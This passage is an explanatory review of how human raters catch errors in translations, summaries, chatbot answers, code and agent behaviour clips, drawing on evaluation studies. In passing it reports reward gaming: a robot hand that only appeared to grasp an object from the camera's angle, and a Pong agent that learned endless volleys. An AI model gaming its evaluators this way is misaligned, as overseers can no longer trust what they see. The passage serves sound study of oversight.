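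The researchers presented the same segments alone, in a normal document, and in a document assembled from several systems' translations. In the assembled documents, terms, names and formality could change from one segment to the next.

| | Average score | Errors marked per segment | Time per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 85.6 | 2.36 | 76 s |
| Normal document | 86.1 | 2.31 | 61 s |
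| Mixed document | 86.9 | 2.37 | 56 s |

The mixed documents scored no worse than the normal ones. But when three people saw matching passages side by side and were asked which read like the work of a single translator, they picked the normal passage 87.3% of the time. The inconsistency was noticeable, but raters using ESA were judging segments and had no obvious place to report it.

Raters may have recorded a little of the inconsistency in mixed documents. When Kim and colleagues compared matching segments, those in mixed documents had 0.15 more marked errors on average, with a 90% confidence interval that excludes zero. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.5 as equivalent. Mixing also affects only the consistency of wording and doesn't add wrong pronouns or contradictory facts, which raters might find easier to attach to a particular segment.

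Context made the raters in Kim and colleagues' study faster, whereas WMT's raters became slower when they could see the whole document. WMT's 2019 raters had already read the preceding sentences when they reached each new one. When Kim and colleagues' raters saw a segment alone, without the preceding text, they may have spent time working out what it referred to.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes ESA and MQM as the de facto gold standards at WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA on multi-paragraph documents in 2025, with MQM used for two language pairs. For the next round, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive version of ESA, which means judging several translations at once, as the full title of *Contrastive ESA* (2026) indicates.

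Comparing translations could help raters catch some flaws they would otherwise need context to catch. A rater who saw "Ullambana" in one system's version of a sentence and "Python" in another's would know something was wrong without reading the rest of the article. The comparison would not help if every system made the same mistake.

*In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems in the 2026 results. Each error has a severity, minor or major, but no type. To find out how often raters reported inconsistencies between sentences, someone would have to classify the marked passages.

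### Where smaller units help

Judging small units has drawbacks in translation but helps with long summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. Its material included 227-word summaries of roughly 5,200-word science fiction stories. Raters either gave the whole summary one score or judged each clause as supported or unsupported. With the second method, the summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

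When raters judged story summaries clause by clause instead of scoring each summary as a whole, the standard deviation between their scores for the same summary fell from 18.5 to 6.8 on a 100-point scale. For summaries of biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order.

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because averaging many small judgments evens out random differences. A 227-word summary has about 25 clauses. If raters had a 15% chance of marking each clause as unsupported, without reading anything, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, almost the same as the real raters'. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from an earlier study, so the two sets of scores may differ for other reasons.

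A test by Krishna and colleagues provides better evidence of detection. They altered 50 clauses, for example by changing a name or adding a negation, and left another 50 unchanged. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. The researchers did not run the same test with whole-summary scores, so the result doesn't show how much judging individual clauses improves detection.

Raters judged small units well when they could also see the whole text. Highlighting relevant passages in the source hardly changed their accuracy, though it sped up the first few judgments. Almost all who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first. Pronouns in the summary often made no sense without the plot, and raters had to search the whole story to confirm that a claim had no support.

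Having a source document also changes which flaws raters miss when they judge small units. If two clauses contradict each other, a consistent source can't support both, so a rater who checks each clause against it will reject at least one. Raters who work clause by clause miss contradictions mainly when they have no source, or when they judge each clause by whether it sounds plausible.

At the median of 41 seconds per clause, checking 25 clauses takes about 17 minutes. Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of the clauses ranked summaries in much the same order as checking all of them (rank correlation 0.78 to 0.89). But the summaries they studied contained many errors, and they warn that partial checking may work poorly when errors are few. If a summary has only one false clause, a rater who checks a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of not seeing it.

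### Clips of behavior and generated video

Raters judge behavior, such as a simulated robot walking, over a length of time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people to compare pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds to answer.

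The researchers used the answers to train a reward model, which predicts a value for every frame. The predicted chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted values of all the frames in each clip. One answer therefore affects the predicted values of every frame in both clips, but it doesn't show which frames the rater based it on. This helps explain why longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

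Very short clips also wasted raters' time, because people needed a while just to understand the situation. If this takes two seconds and the rater then watches each clip once, comparing two 0.2-second clips takes 2.4 seconds, and comparing two 1.5-second clips takes 5. The longer clips show more than seven times as much behavior in about twice the time. Beyond a certain length, the time for each comparison grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

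The researchers also tried single frames on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. But a program supplied the answers in that test from the task's true score, so the result shows that comparing single frames gives the reward model less information, not what people overlook in a still. There is some evidence about people, though weak, from the game Q*bert, where an agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, while agents trained on the program's answers eventually did nearly as well as ones trained on the true score. The researchers suggest that short clips of the game may have been confusing to judge.

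Some bad behavior takes longer than two seconds to show. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their feedback at the start of training, a Pong-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The failure was caused by the lack of feedback later in training, not by the length of the clips, but a two-second clip of such a volley would look like competent play. A camera angle can also hide flaws, as it did with a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

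Raters judging generated video should miss different flaws in stills than in moving clips. A still gives a rater time to count fingers but can't show a cup vanishing or feet sliding across the floor. In a clip that runs at 24 frames a second, a hand that has six fingers in just one frame is visible for about 0.04 seconds. Visitors in Kamali and colleagues' study missed many flaws in still pictures even when they had a full second to look.

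To measure this trade-off, researchers could show the same flawed videos as stills, as a single playback and as a loop that raters can pause. Recent studies tend to show whole clips. In *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026), raters saw two rows of three clips, all playing together in a loop, and picked the row they would rather watch. They were asked to watch one full playback before choosing. A rater who divided that playback evenly among the six clips would look directly at each for only a sixth of its length. Because raters only picked the row they preferred, their votes don't show which flaws they noticed.

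### One answer checked by sentence and as a whole

Suppose a chatbot gives ten sentences of advice on disinfecting a kitchen with diluted bleach. Sentence 5 says that the chemist Claude Berthollet first made liquid bleach in 1889, which is a century too late. Sentence 2 tells the reader to mix a fresh solution every day, but sentence 9 says that a mixed bottle keeps for a month. No sentence warns against combining bleach with vinegar or ammonia, which releases toxic gas.

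A rater who sees the sentences one at a time is fairly likely to look up the date. Sentences 2 and 9 sound like reasonable advice on their own, so the rater will probably accept them without looking up how long diluted bleach lasts. The rater can't report the missing warning, because they can only judge the ten sentences that are there. A rater who flags only the date will record the answer as 90% correct.

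A rater who reads the whole answer can notice all three flaws but may overlook the date, which looks like a minor detail. The table gives an invented chance of catching each flaw. The last column is for a rater who checks the sentences first and then the whole answer, assuming that misses on the two passes are independent.

| | Sentences alone | Whole answer | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 60% | 40% | 76% |
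| Contradiction | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| Missing warning | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Average number of flaws caught | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 64% | 79% | 92% |

With these numbers, raters catch more flaws by reading the whole answer, but checking individual sentences would work better if wrong dates were the only problem. Counting by answer instead of by flaw would give a hit rate of 79% for whole answers, even though raters caught only 40% of the flaws.

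A single verdict on the answer also doesn't show how serious the flaws were. One rater might take a point off for the date and another for the missing warning, so a harmless slip and a dangerous omission get the same score. Averaging sentence scores is worse, because the date counts for a tenth of the total while the missing warning isn't counted at all, since there is no sentence to mark down.

Some automatic checkers already review both individual sentences and the whole document. The checker described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) splits a translation into sentences and works through them, which makes the language model less likely to skip parts of a long text. It then checks the reassembled document for consistency in a separate pass.

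A human rater could do the same, but would have to read the answer twice. A second reading won't reveal the missing warning to someone who isn't thinking about what bleach advice should include. The developer could ask the rater to list the warnings the answer should contain before showing it to them, much as Fox and colleagues' machine judges caught more omissions after listing the facts of a consultation. The rater would then know to look for the missing warning, if they know that bleach and vinegar shouldn't be mixed.

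## Overall scores, marked spans and suggested errors

Asking raters to list the warnings an answer should contain changes what they look for without changing the answer, and so does the rating form. Raters may have to give one overall score, answer yes or no for each kind of error, or mark the exact words that are wrong. The form may also show machine-suggested errors for them to confirm.

### What one score leaves room for

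An overall score combines qualities that take very different amounts of work to judge. A rater who has read an answer already knows whether it is fluent, polite and on topic, but checking whether its claims are true can take minutes per claim. The score doesn't show which qualities the rater checked, so a rater in a hurry can score the answer on the easy ones alone.

This shortcut works fairly well as long as polished answers tend to be accurate. Suppose the more polished of two answers is more accurate in 70% of pairs. A rater who always picks the more polished answer is then right 70% of the time without checking anything. Checking would change the vote in the other 30% of pairs.

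*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much each kind of error lowers a text's overall score. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers said whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less.

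Factual errors may have received a low weight because the second group missed them, or noticed them and thought them minor. The first group's error reports were also unreliable, as a later experiment in the same paper shows. Mistakes in those reports would make factual errors seem to matter less than they did.

Even when workers are asked about each kind of error separately, their judgments aren't fully independent. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch makes an output irrelevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true, and the instructions asked workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked these outputs as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than other outputs. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of a response and then judge the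 individual errors to match.

The workers who checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores matched the errors they reported more closely than the other group's scores did. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist drew attention to those errors. The match may also be closer partly because the same people made both judgments. A worker who wrongly suspected a false fact would probably have lowered the score as well.

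### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects error reports by giving five models from 2023, including Llama 2, hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves as a stand-in for experts. The table shows the share of outputs that each group marked as flawed, excluding refusals.

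| Tone | False facts: crowdworkers | False facts: experts | Misstated request: crowdworkers | Misstated request: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Experts found the most false facts in the assertive outputs, while crowdworkers found the fewest there. If the experts were right, crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the cautious outputs with false facts, 21% of those written without an instruction about tone, and 9% of the assertive ones. These upper limits assume that every crowdworker report was correct.

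Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Workers could find misstatements of the request by comparing two texts on the screen, yet they also missed more of these when the tone was assertive. They reported repetition in only 1.2% of assertive outputs, while the experts found it in 10.5%.

The short time workers spent probably contributed. The researchers told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but paid £0.60 for checking two outputs. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both. People without the *U-Lens* tool took longer than that, on average, to do a single check.

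Crowdworkers reported false facts in 5.1% of simple-language outputs and 4.4% of complex-language ones, while the experts reported them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The workers therefore missed a slightly smaller share of the false facts in complex text than in simple text. They often overlooked repetition in complex text, reporting it in 3.2% of outputs, compared with 15.2% for the experts.

The expert figures are rough. If the researchers divided the 300 outputs evenly among the five styles, each rate rests on only about 6 to 15 outputs with false facts. The experts were also the people testing the hypothesis. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which may have made their errors easier to find regardless of tone. The paper gives only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether assertive wording made workers worse at recognizing errors or just more reluctant to report them.

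A later experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), measured accuracy more directly. In it, 404 people, some with help from a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

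### Satisfaction with false answers

People can value accuracy and still be satisfied with a false answer. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) showed 96 crowdworkers answers to ten search questions, some correct and some with planted errors. One false answer recommended the Penedès region of Spain for its Malbec, which the region doesn't produce, and linked to a page about wine tours there.

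Neither the planted errors nor a missing or invalid source significantly affected satisfaction. Yet people who believed an answer was correct were more satisfied with it (correlation 0.63), so they evidently cared about correctness but were poor at recognizing it. They may have noticed the errors a little. The researchers write that the errors did not significantly affect ratings of correctness, but their results list a p-value of 0.014, below the threshold they set.

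In a second study, 27 workers read answers on debatable topics, such as how Watergate affected President Nixon's legacy. Some answers covered several viewpoints evenly, some mentioned several but developed only one, and some gave only one. The diversity of viewpoints did affect the workers' satisfaction.

The contrast may simply be because readers can often see from the text that an answer is one-sided, while the false claim about Malbec looks like any other sentence. The two studies used different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that people care more about diversity than about truth. The effect of planted errors also varied from question to question, so the average may hide some errors that people did notice.

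### Marking the exact words

Span marking requires a rater to point to the flaw, so a vague bad impression isn't enough. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, introduced a version called Scarecrow, which has four steps:

1. Select the smallest stretch of text that contains the problem.
2. Choose one of ten types, such as bad math, redundancy or self-contradiction.
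3. Rate the severity from 1 (almost no effect) to 3 (the error nearly ruins the text).
4. Explain the problem in a few words.

For repetition and self-contradiction, workers also mark the earlier passage that the later one repeats or contradicts. This lets them report inconsistencies between sentences, which the translators given Kim and colleagues' mixed documents had no way to do.

Workers took a median of 212 seconds to mark the errors in a paragraph that takes about half a minute to read. Although they had passed a paid training course, Dou and colleagues describe them as having "high precision and low recall", meaning that most of what each worker marked was a real error but each missed many others.

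The researchers therefore had ten people mark every paragraph. If each person has a 20% chance of marking an error, and their misses are independent, ten people together will catch 89% of errors. At 10% each, they will catch 65%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. Workers also marked errors in human-written news paragraphs, most often passages that supposedly strayed from the opening sentence. The researchers suspect many of these marks were mistaken.

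Dou and colleagues also compared each worker with the other nine, word by word. On average, a worker marked 35% of the words that any of the others had marked as redundant, 9% of those marked as self-contradictory, 3% of those marked as false according to general knowledge, and 2% of those marked as violating common sense.

These figures understate how often people noticed real errors. A word counted as missed if any of the nine others had marked it, even by mistake, and two people who notice the same error may select different words. Workers were also not supposed to look anything up, so they marked doubtful claims as "Needs Google", which affected the result for facts. The texts came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the rates would probably differ for current models, whose errors are subtler.

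Raters' marks can also have low precision. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hired crowdworkers to mark errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Only 50 of 230 applicants passed the qualifying test. The researchers reviewed 108 of the resulting marks and judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct, 31 wrong and 7 impossible to decide. The other 17 were on real problems but had the wrong error type, so they could still help a developer who needs only an error's location.

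Kasner and colleagues note that span marking works poorly for omissions. A form can make up for this with a separate question about what the text leaves out.

### What an unmarked text means

Kasner and colleagues also examined 2,854 translations from English that professional translators had checked for WMT in 2024. The translators marked no errors in 66% of them, but this share varied widely by language. The table compares the translators with the average of six language models that marked the same kind of errors.

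| Translation into | Left unmarked by people | Left unmarked by models |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Russian | 58.7% | 25.9% |
| Czech | 66.1% | 27.0% |
| Spanish | 70.3% | 38.9% |
| Chinese | 85.1% | 34.6% |
| Japanese | 87.5% | 28.7% |

Translation systems may really have done much better in Japanese than in Icelandic. But people left far more Japanese translations unmarked than Czech ones, while the models left about as many of each unmarked, so the Japanese translators may have been more lenient or less thorough. The models' marks aren't reliable enough to show which explanation is right, because the models often marked text that was fine. Two of them marked errors in more than 90% of the translations.

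An unmarked translation may be free of errors, or it may contain errors that the rater missed or didn't look for. If a rater marks 15 of 100 translations and every mark is correct, the marks don't show whether only those 15 were flawed or whether 50 were and the rater caught 30% of them.

A second rater helps to estimate how many translations are flawed, including those that neither rater marked. Suppose two raters independently mark 15 translations each as flawed, and 5 of those translations are marked by both. The second rater has caught a third of the flawed translations that the first one found. If that rate holds for all the flawed translations, there are about 15 × 15 / 5 = 45 of them. With an overlap of 14, the estimate would be about 16. The estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to spot, because both raters then find the same easy ones. Wrong marks would also distort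 it.

A developer can also add a button for raters to confirm that an unmarked text has no errors. A rater can click it without reading the text, but it distinguishes texts the rater claims to have checked from texts they skipped.

### Correct edits, poor sentences

Raters who catch every local flaw can still reach a different verdict than they would by judging the text as a whole. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) had three native English speakers judge corrected sentences in two ways. In one, the annotators identified the errors in the original and decided whether each edit fixed one, and the researchers ranked the corrections by a score that penalizes bad edits more heavily than uncorrected errors. In the other, the annotators ranked the corrected sentences as wholes.

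One learner wrote a question that began "Do one who suffered from this disease" and ended "keep it a secret of infrom their relatives?" A system changed this to "Does someone who suffers from this disease keep it a secret from their relatives?" This correction tied for first place when judged by its edits but came last when judged as a sentence. It is grammatical, but the learner was apparently asking whether people should keep the disease secret or inform their relatives, and the correction loses that meaning.

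Agreement between the two methods on individual sentences was only 0.36 out of a possible 1. Inconsistent annotators don't fully explain this, because agreement was higher when the same person repeated a judgment using the same method (0.61 for edits and 0.71 for whole sentences).

Most of these differences canceled out across many sentences, and the two methods' rankings of whole systems agreed at 0.83. A developer who only wants to know which system is better can therefore use either method. The choice matters more to a developer training a reward model on individual comparisons.

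### Correcting a machine's suggestions

Many annotation projects use pre-annotation, in which a machine fills in the answers and people correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

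How often people caught a wrong suggestion depended on the kind of error. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected 31% of errors that could be noticed only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Only 21% of people accepted one correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of reporting emissions from electricity.

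The researchers randomly varied three conditions:

- **Effort:** Some people had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- **First impression:** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** Half of the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

The first impression and the bonus made no clear difference to accuracy on the remaining seven tables. Having to enter the right figure led people to reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their accuracy hardly changed (68%, compared with 66% for people who did not have to). This looks like a shift in criterion, since each rejection took extra work. Scarecrow's four steps could have the same effect, because a worker with a slight doubt can avoid them by marking nothing.

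People spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have sped up with practice or become less careful. But everyone saw the same three tables first, so those tables may simply have taken longer to read.

After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors, people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer incorrect suggestions but rejected more correct ones. This resembles the trade-off in factory inspection, although the participants chose their own pace.

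Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI at least a week before the task, those with more negative views rejected more suggestions overall and were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. A developer who recruits only AI enthusiasts may therefore get raters who miss more errors. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy.

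Suggesting errors to raters can save time. In *AI-assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2025) filled in likely translation errors before the raters started. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and the researchers judged the ratings to be about as good.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Raters tend to agree with a machine's label more often when they see it before judging. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had human judges and GPT-4o label whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. The human judges chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see its label first.

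The two figures cover different sets of topics (22 and 14), so some of the rise may come from easier material. The labels seem to have mainly affected borderline cases. The share of cases that GPT-4o rated as partial support and the human rated as no support fell from 15.1% to 8.5%. The share with a much clearer conflict, where GPT-4o's rating was full support and the human's was no support, stayed at about 6%.

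Higher agreement doesn't show whether the judges became more accurate. Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a machine does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 62% of items. If the raters start copying the machine on a random half of the items, agreement rises to 81%, but their accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. If instead the machine is right 80% of the time and the raters 70%, the same copying still raises agreement from 62% to 81%, but the raters' accuracy improves from 70% to 75%.

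Agreement between two raters has the same weakness if both have seen the same suggestion, because they also agree when both accept a wrong one. Beck and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used such agreement to measure the quality of pre-annotation and may have overestimated it.

Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. In the first group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. In the second group, the figures were 52% and 37%. The original judges had sometimes overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the end of the sentence it was checking.

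This suggests that GPT-4o's labels could have helped the judges. But the main danger of showing the labels is that a judge may adopt a wrong one. A review of disagreements can't find those cases, because the judge and GPT-4o agree. Finding them would require rechecking a sample of the agreements too.

### Critiques written by models

A critique states what is wrong and often why, so the rater can check the claim. In Drury's model of inspection, the critic does much of the searching and the rater makes the decision.

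In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed raters a language model's critiques of summaries. These raters found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The researchers also had people write deliberately but subtly misleading summaries, and critiques raised the share of these planted flaws that raters found from 27% to 45%.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize code written by ChatGPT. The model caught more bugs than the contractors paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had rated flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

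The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. The person therefore helped mainly by rejecting false criticisms, which takes the knowledge and time to test them. A confident critique of sound code may persuade a rater who lacks either, much as assertive answers persuaded crowdworkers.

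Both studies used models that are now far behind the best available. Current critics probably find more flaws, but the flaws in current outputs are also harder to find.

### Highlights and the flaws they leave out

A highlight marks a doubtful passage without identifying the error. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) colored parts of an AI's answers by the model's confidence. With the coloring, people noticed wrong information much more often and made more accurate decisions. Highlights can also save raters from checking error-free statements, as they did in *U-Lens*.

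Whether highlighting helps depends on how the system chooses what to highlight. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two methods with 30 programmers. Highlighting the code that a programmer was most likely to change made people faster and their edits more targeted. Highlighting the code that the model had been least likely to write gave no benefit over leaving the code unmarked. A model may assign a low probability to a correct but unusual name and a high probability to a common mistake.

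Highlights can also draw attention away from everything else. In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), people looked for targets in noisy images, and for some of them a simulated system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks improved performance overall, but people missed more of the unmarked targets and looked at less of each image than when there were no marks.

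If this carries over to text, highlights could raise the total number of flaws caught while making some kinds much harder to catch. Suppose an answer has ten flaws, and a rater working alone would catch half of them. A system highlights seven. The rater now catches 90% of the highlighted flaws but skims the rest of the answer and catches only 20% of the other three.

| | Caught among the 7 highlighted | Caught among the other 3 | Total missed |
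|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| With highlights | 6.3 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

With highlights, the rater misses fewer flaws overall, but more than three-quarters of the missed flaws are ones the machine also failed to detect, compared with 30% without highlights. A developer who tests the system only on flaws it can detect would see the improvement but would not see that the rater catches fewer of the other flaws.

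Raters should catch more flaws on their own if they mark the text before the highlights appear. Similarly, hurried people were less likely to accept faulty AI advice when they answered first. But this order takes longer, and raters who know that highlights are coming may put less effort into the first pass. A developer could test for this by telling only half of the raters about the highlights in advance and comparing what the two groups mark before seeing them.

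## How the length and layout of an answer affect checking

Besides marking a finished answer with highlights and suggested errors, a developer can change the answer's layout and choose how much reasoning to show with it. Both choices affect what a rater can compare.

### One solution in four layouts

Suppose a pump adds 12 liters of water a minute to a 240-liter tank while a leak drains 4. A chatbot has at least four ways to present the time needed to fill the tank.

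| Layout | What the rater sees | What the rater can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 30 minutes | The answer with the rater's own solution |
| Chain of steps | 12 − 4 = 8; 240 ÷ 8 = 30 | Each step with the question and the step before |
| Plan, then execution | Plan: find the net rate, then divide the volume by it. Execution: 12 − 4 = 8; 240 ÷ 8 = 30 | The plan with the question, and each step with the plan |
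| Subproblems | How fast does the water rise? 8 liters a minute. How long until it reaches 240 liters? 30 minutes | The small questions with the original one, and each answer with its question |

Some of these comparisons can wrongly reassure a rater. If the chatbot's plan leaves out the leak, the plan will be to divide the volume by the pump's rate, and the calculation will be 240 ÷ 12 = 20. A rater who checks the calculation against the plan will find that they match. The rater will see the flaw only when comparing the plan with the question.

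### Six reasoning formats compared

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested these four layouts and two others on 50 people recruited in university classes. The fifth layout takes a vote among several separately generated chains of steps, and the sixth applies a general template for the type of problem. The researchers used 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats: nine in arithmetic, nine factual questions and nine logic puzzles. For nine of these problems, they planted one error in each of 42 written-out solutions, or traces.

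In the error test, each participant saw one problem in each format, in random order. Only some traces contained an error. Participants selected the step they thought was wrong, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Faulty step located | Sound traces wrongly flagged | People who found it most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
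| Chain of steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Vote among chains | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The researchers' counts support their conclusion that simple chains of steps best help people locate errors, but not their conclusion that chains also best help people detect them. People flagged 92% to 96% of the flawed traces in every format, and chains had the lowest rate by a small margin. Detection may have been easy because participants saw the same problem six times, so a flawed trace stood out against the sound ones. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error.

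Participants located the faulty step more often in chains (95%) than in plans (57%). If the judgments were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A mistake can appear in both a plan and its execution, which may make it harder to say where the error is. But structure doesn't always make errors harder to locate, since participants located 90% of those in subproblems. Even participants who found the right step often misidentified the type of error. Only 10 of the 21 who located the error in a chain chose the type the researchers had recorded, and none of the 12 who located it in a plan did.

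The results for false alarms are weaker. People raised false alarms on 2 of 26 sound chains and 5 of 24 sound subproblem traces, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in four. The formats also covered different mixes of questions. The researchers planted errors in factual questions only in the subproblem and template formats, so all the factual answers shown as chains were sound. If participants were spread evenly over the three kinds of problem, about 17 of the 26 sound chains were for factual questions, probably a much larger share than among the sound subproblem traces. The gap may therefore exist because people raise fewer false alarms on factual questions.

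### Stepping through the reasoning

Making a display interactive may help more than rearranging static text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students each check ten solutions to school math problems. They randomly gave each student one of four displays. One was ordinary text. The other three let students move through the solution with buttons, color-coded the quantities, and put the question and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution.

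| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 s |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 s |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were flawed, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any display. The first column is therefore weak evidence about false alarms. The second column is better evidence, because a student can't find the wrong step by flagging every solution. Students spent about as long on each solution whichever display they had, so extra time doesn't explain the advantage of the interactive displays.

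It is less clear which feature helped. The summary of key numbers might account for much of the gain, because it let students check each figure without searching the question again. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake. Its separate comparisons with ordinary text are significant for accuracy and location but not for time.

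### Short, medium and long answers

A short answer may give a rater little to check except its conclusion, while a long one takes more time to search. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a length in between that helps people catch errors. They asked 24 working professionals to judge 15 AI-written answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven were wrong.

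| Length | Wrong answers correctly rejected (estimate) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

For correct answers, the estimates were between 71% and 81% at every length. The researchers suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is thin, and the intervals are wide and overlap. Each question had an answer of only one length, and the researchers sorted the answers into thirds by word count afterward. There were only seven wrong answers across the three groups, so each group's estimate for wrong answers rests on two or three answers on average. If people reject two wrong answers 30% of the time and another, unusually easy one every time, the group's average is 53%. The statistical model accounts for some questions being harder than others, but it can't reliably separate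 difficulty from length with so few wrong answers. It also doesn't account for differences between participants.

The researchers planted every error by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so each wrong answer contradicted its own argument. One participant noticed "a switch at the end". Length might affect people's performance differently if the error were an invalid step in the middle. The study also can't separate the effect of length from that of reading time. At 240 words a minute, the shortest answer takes about 10 seconds to read and the longest about 38. The longest answer is only about 150 words, so the results may not apply to the longer answers that many raters see.

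The researchers propose writing answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. A developer could plant the same error in all three versions and randomly assign one to each rater. Including error-free versions would show how often raters flag errors that aren't there. Giving some raters a fixed time and others as long as they like would help separate the effects of length and time.

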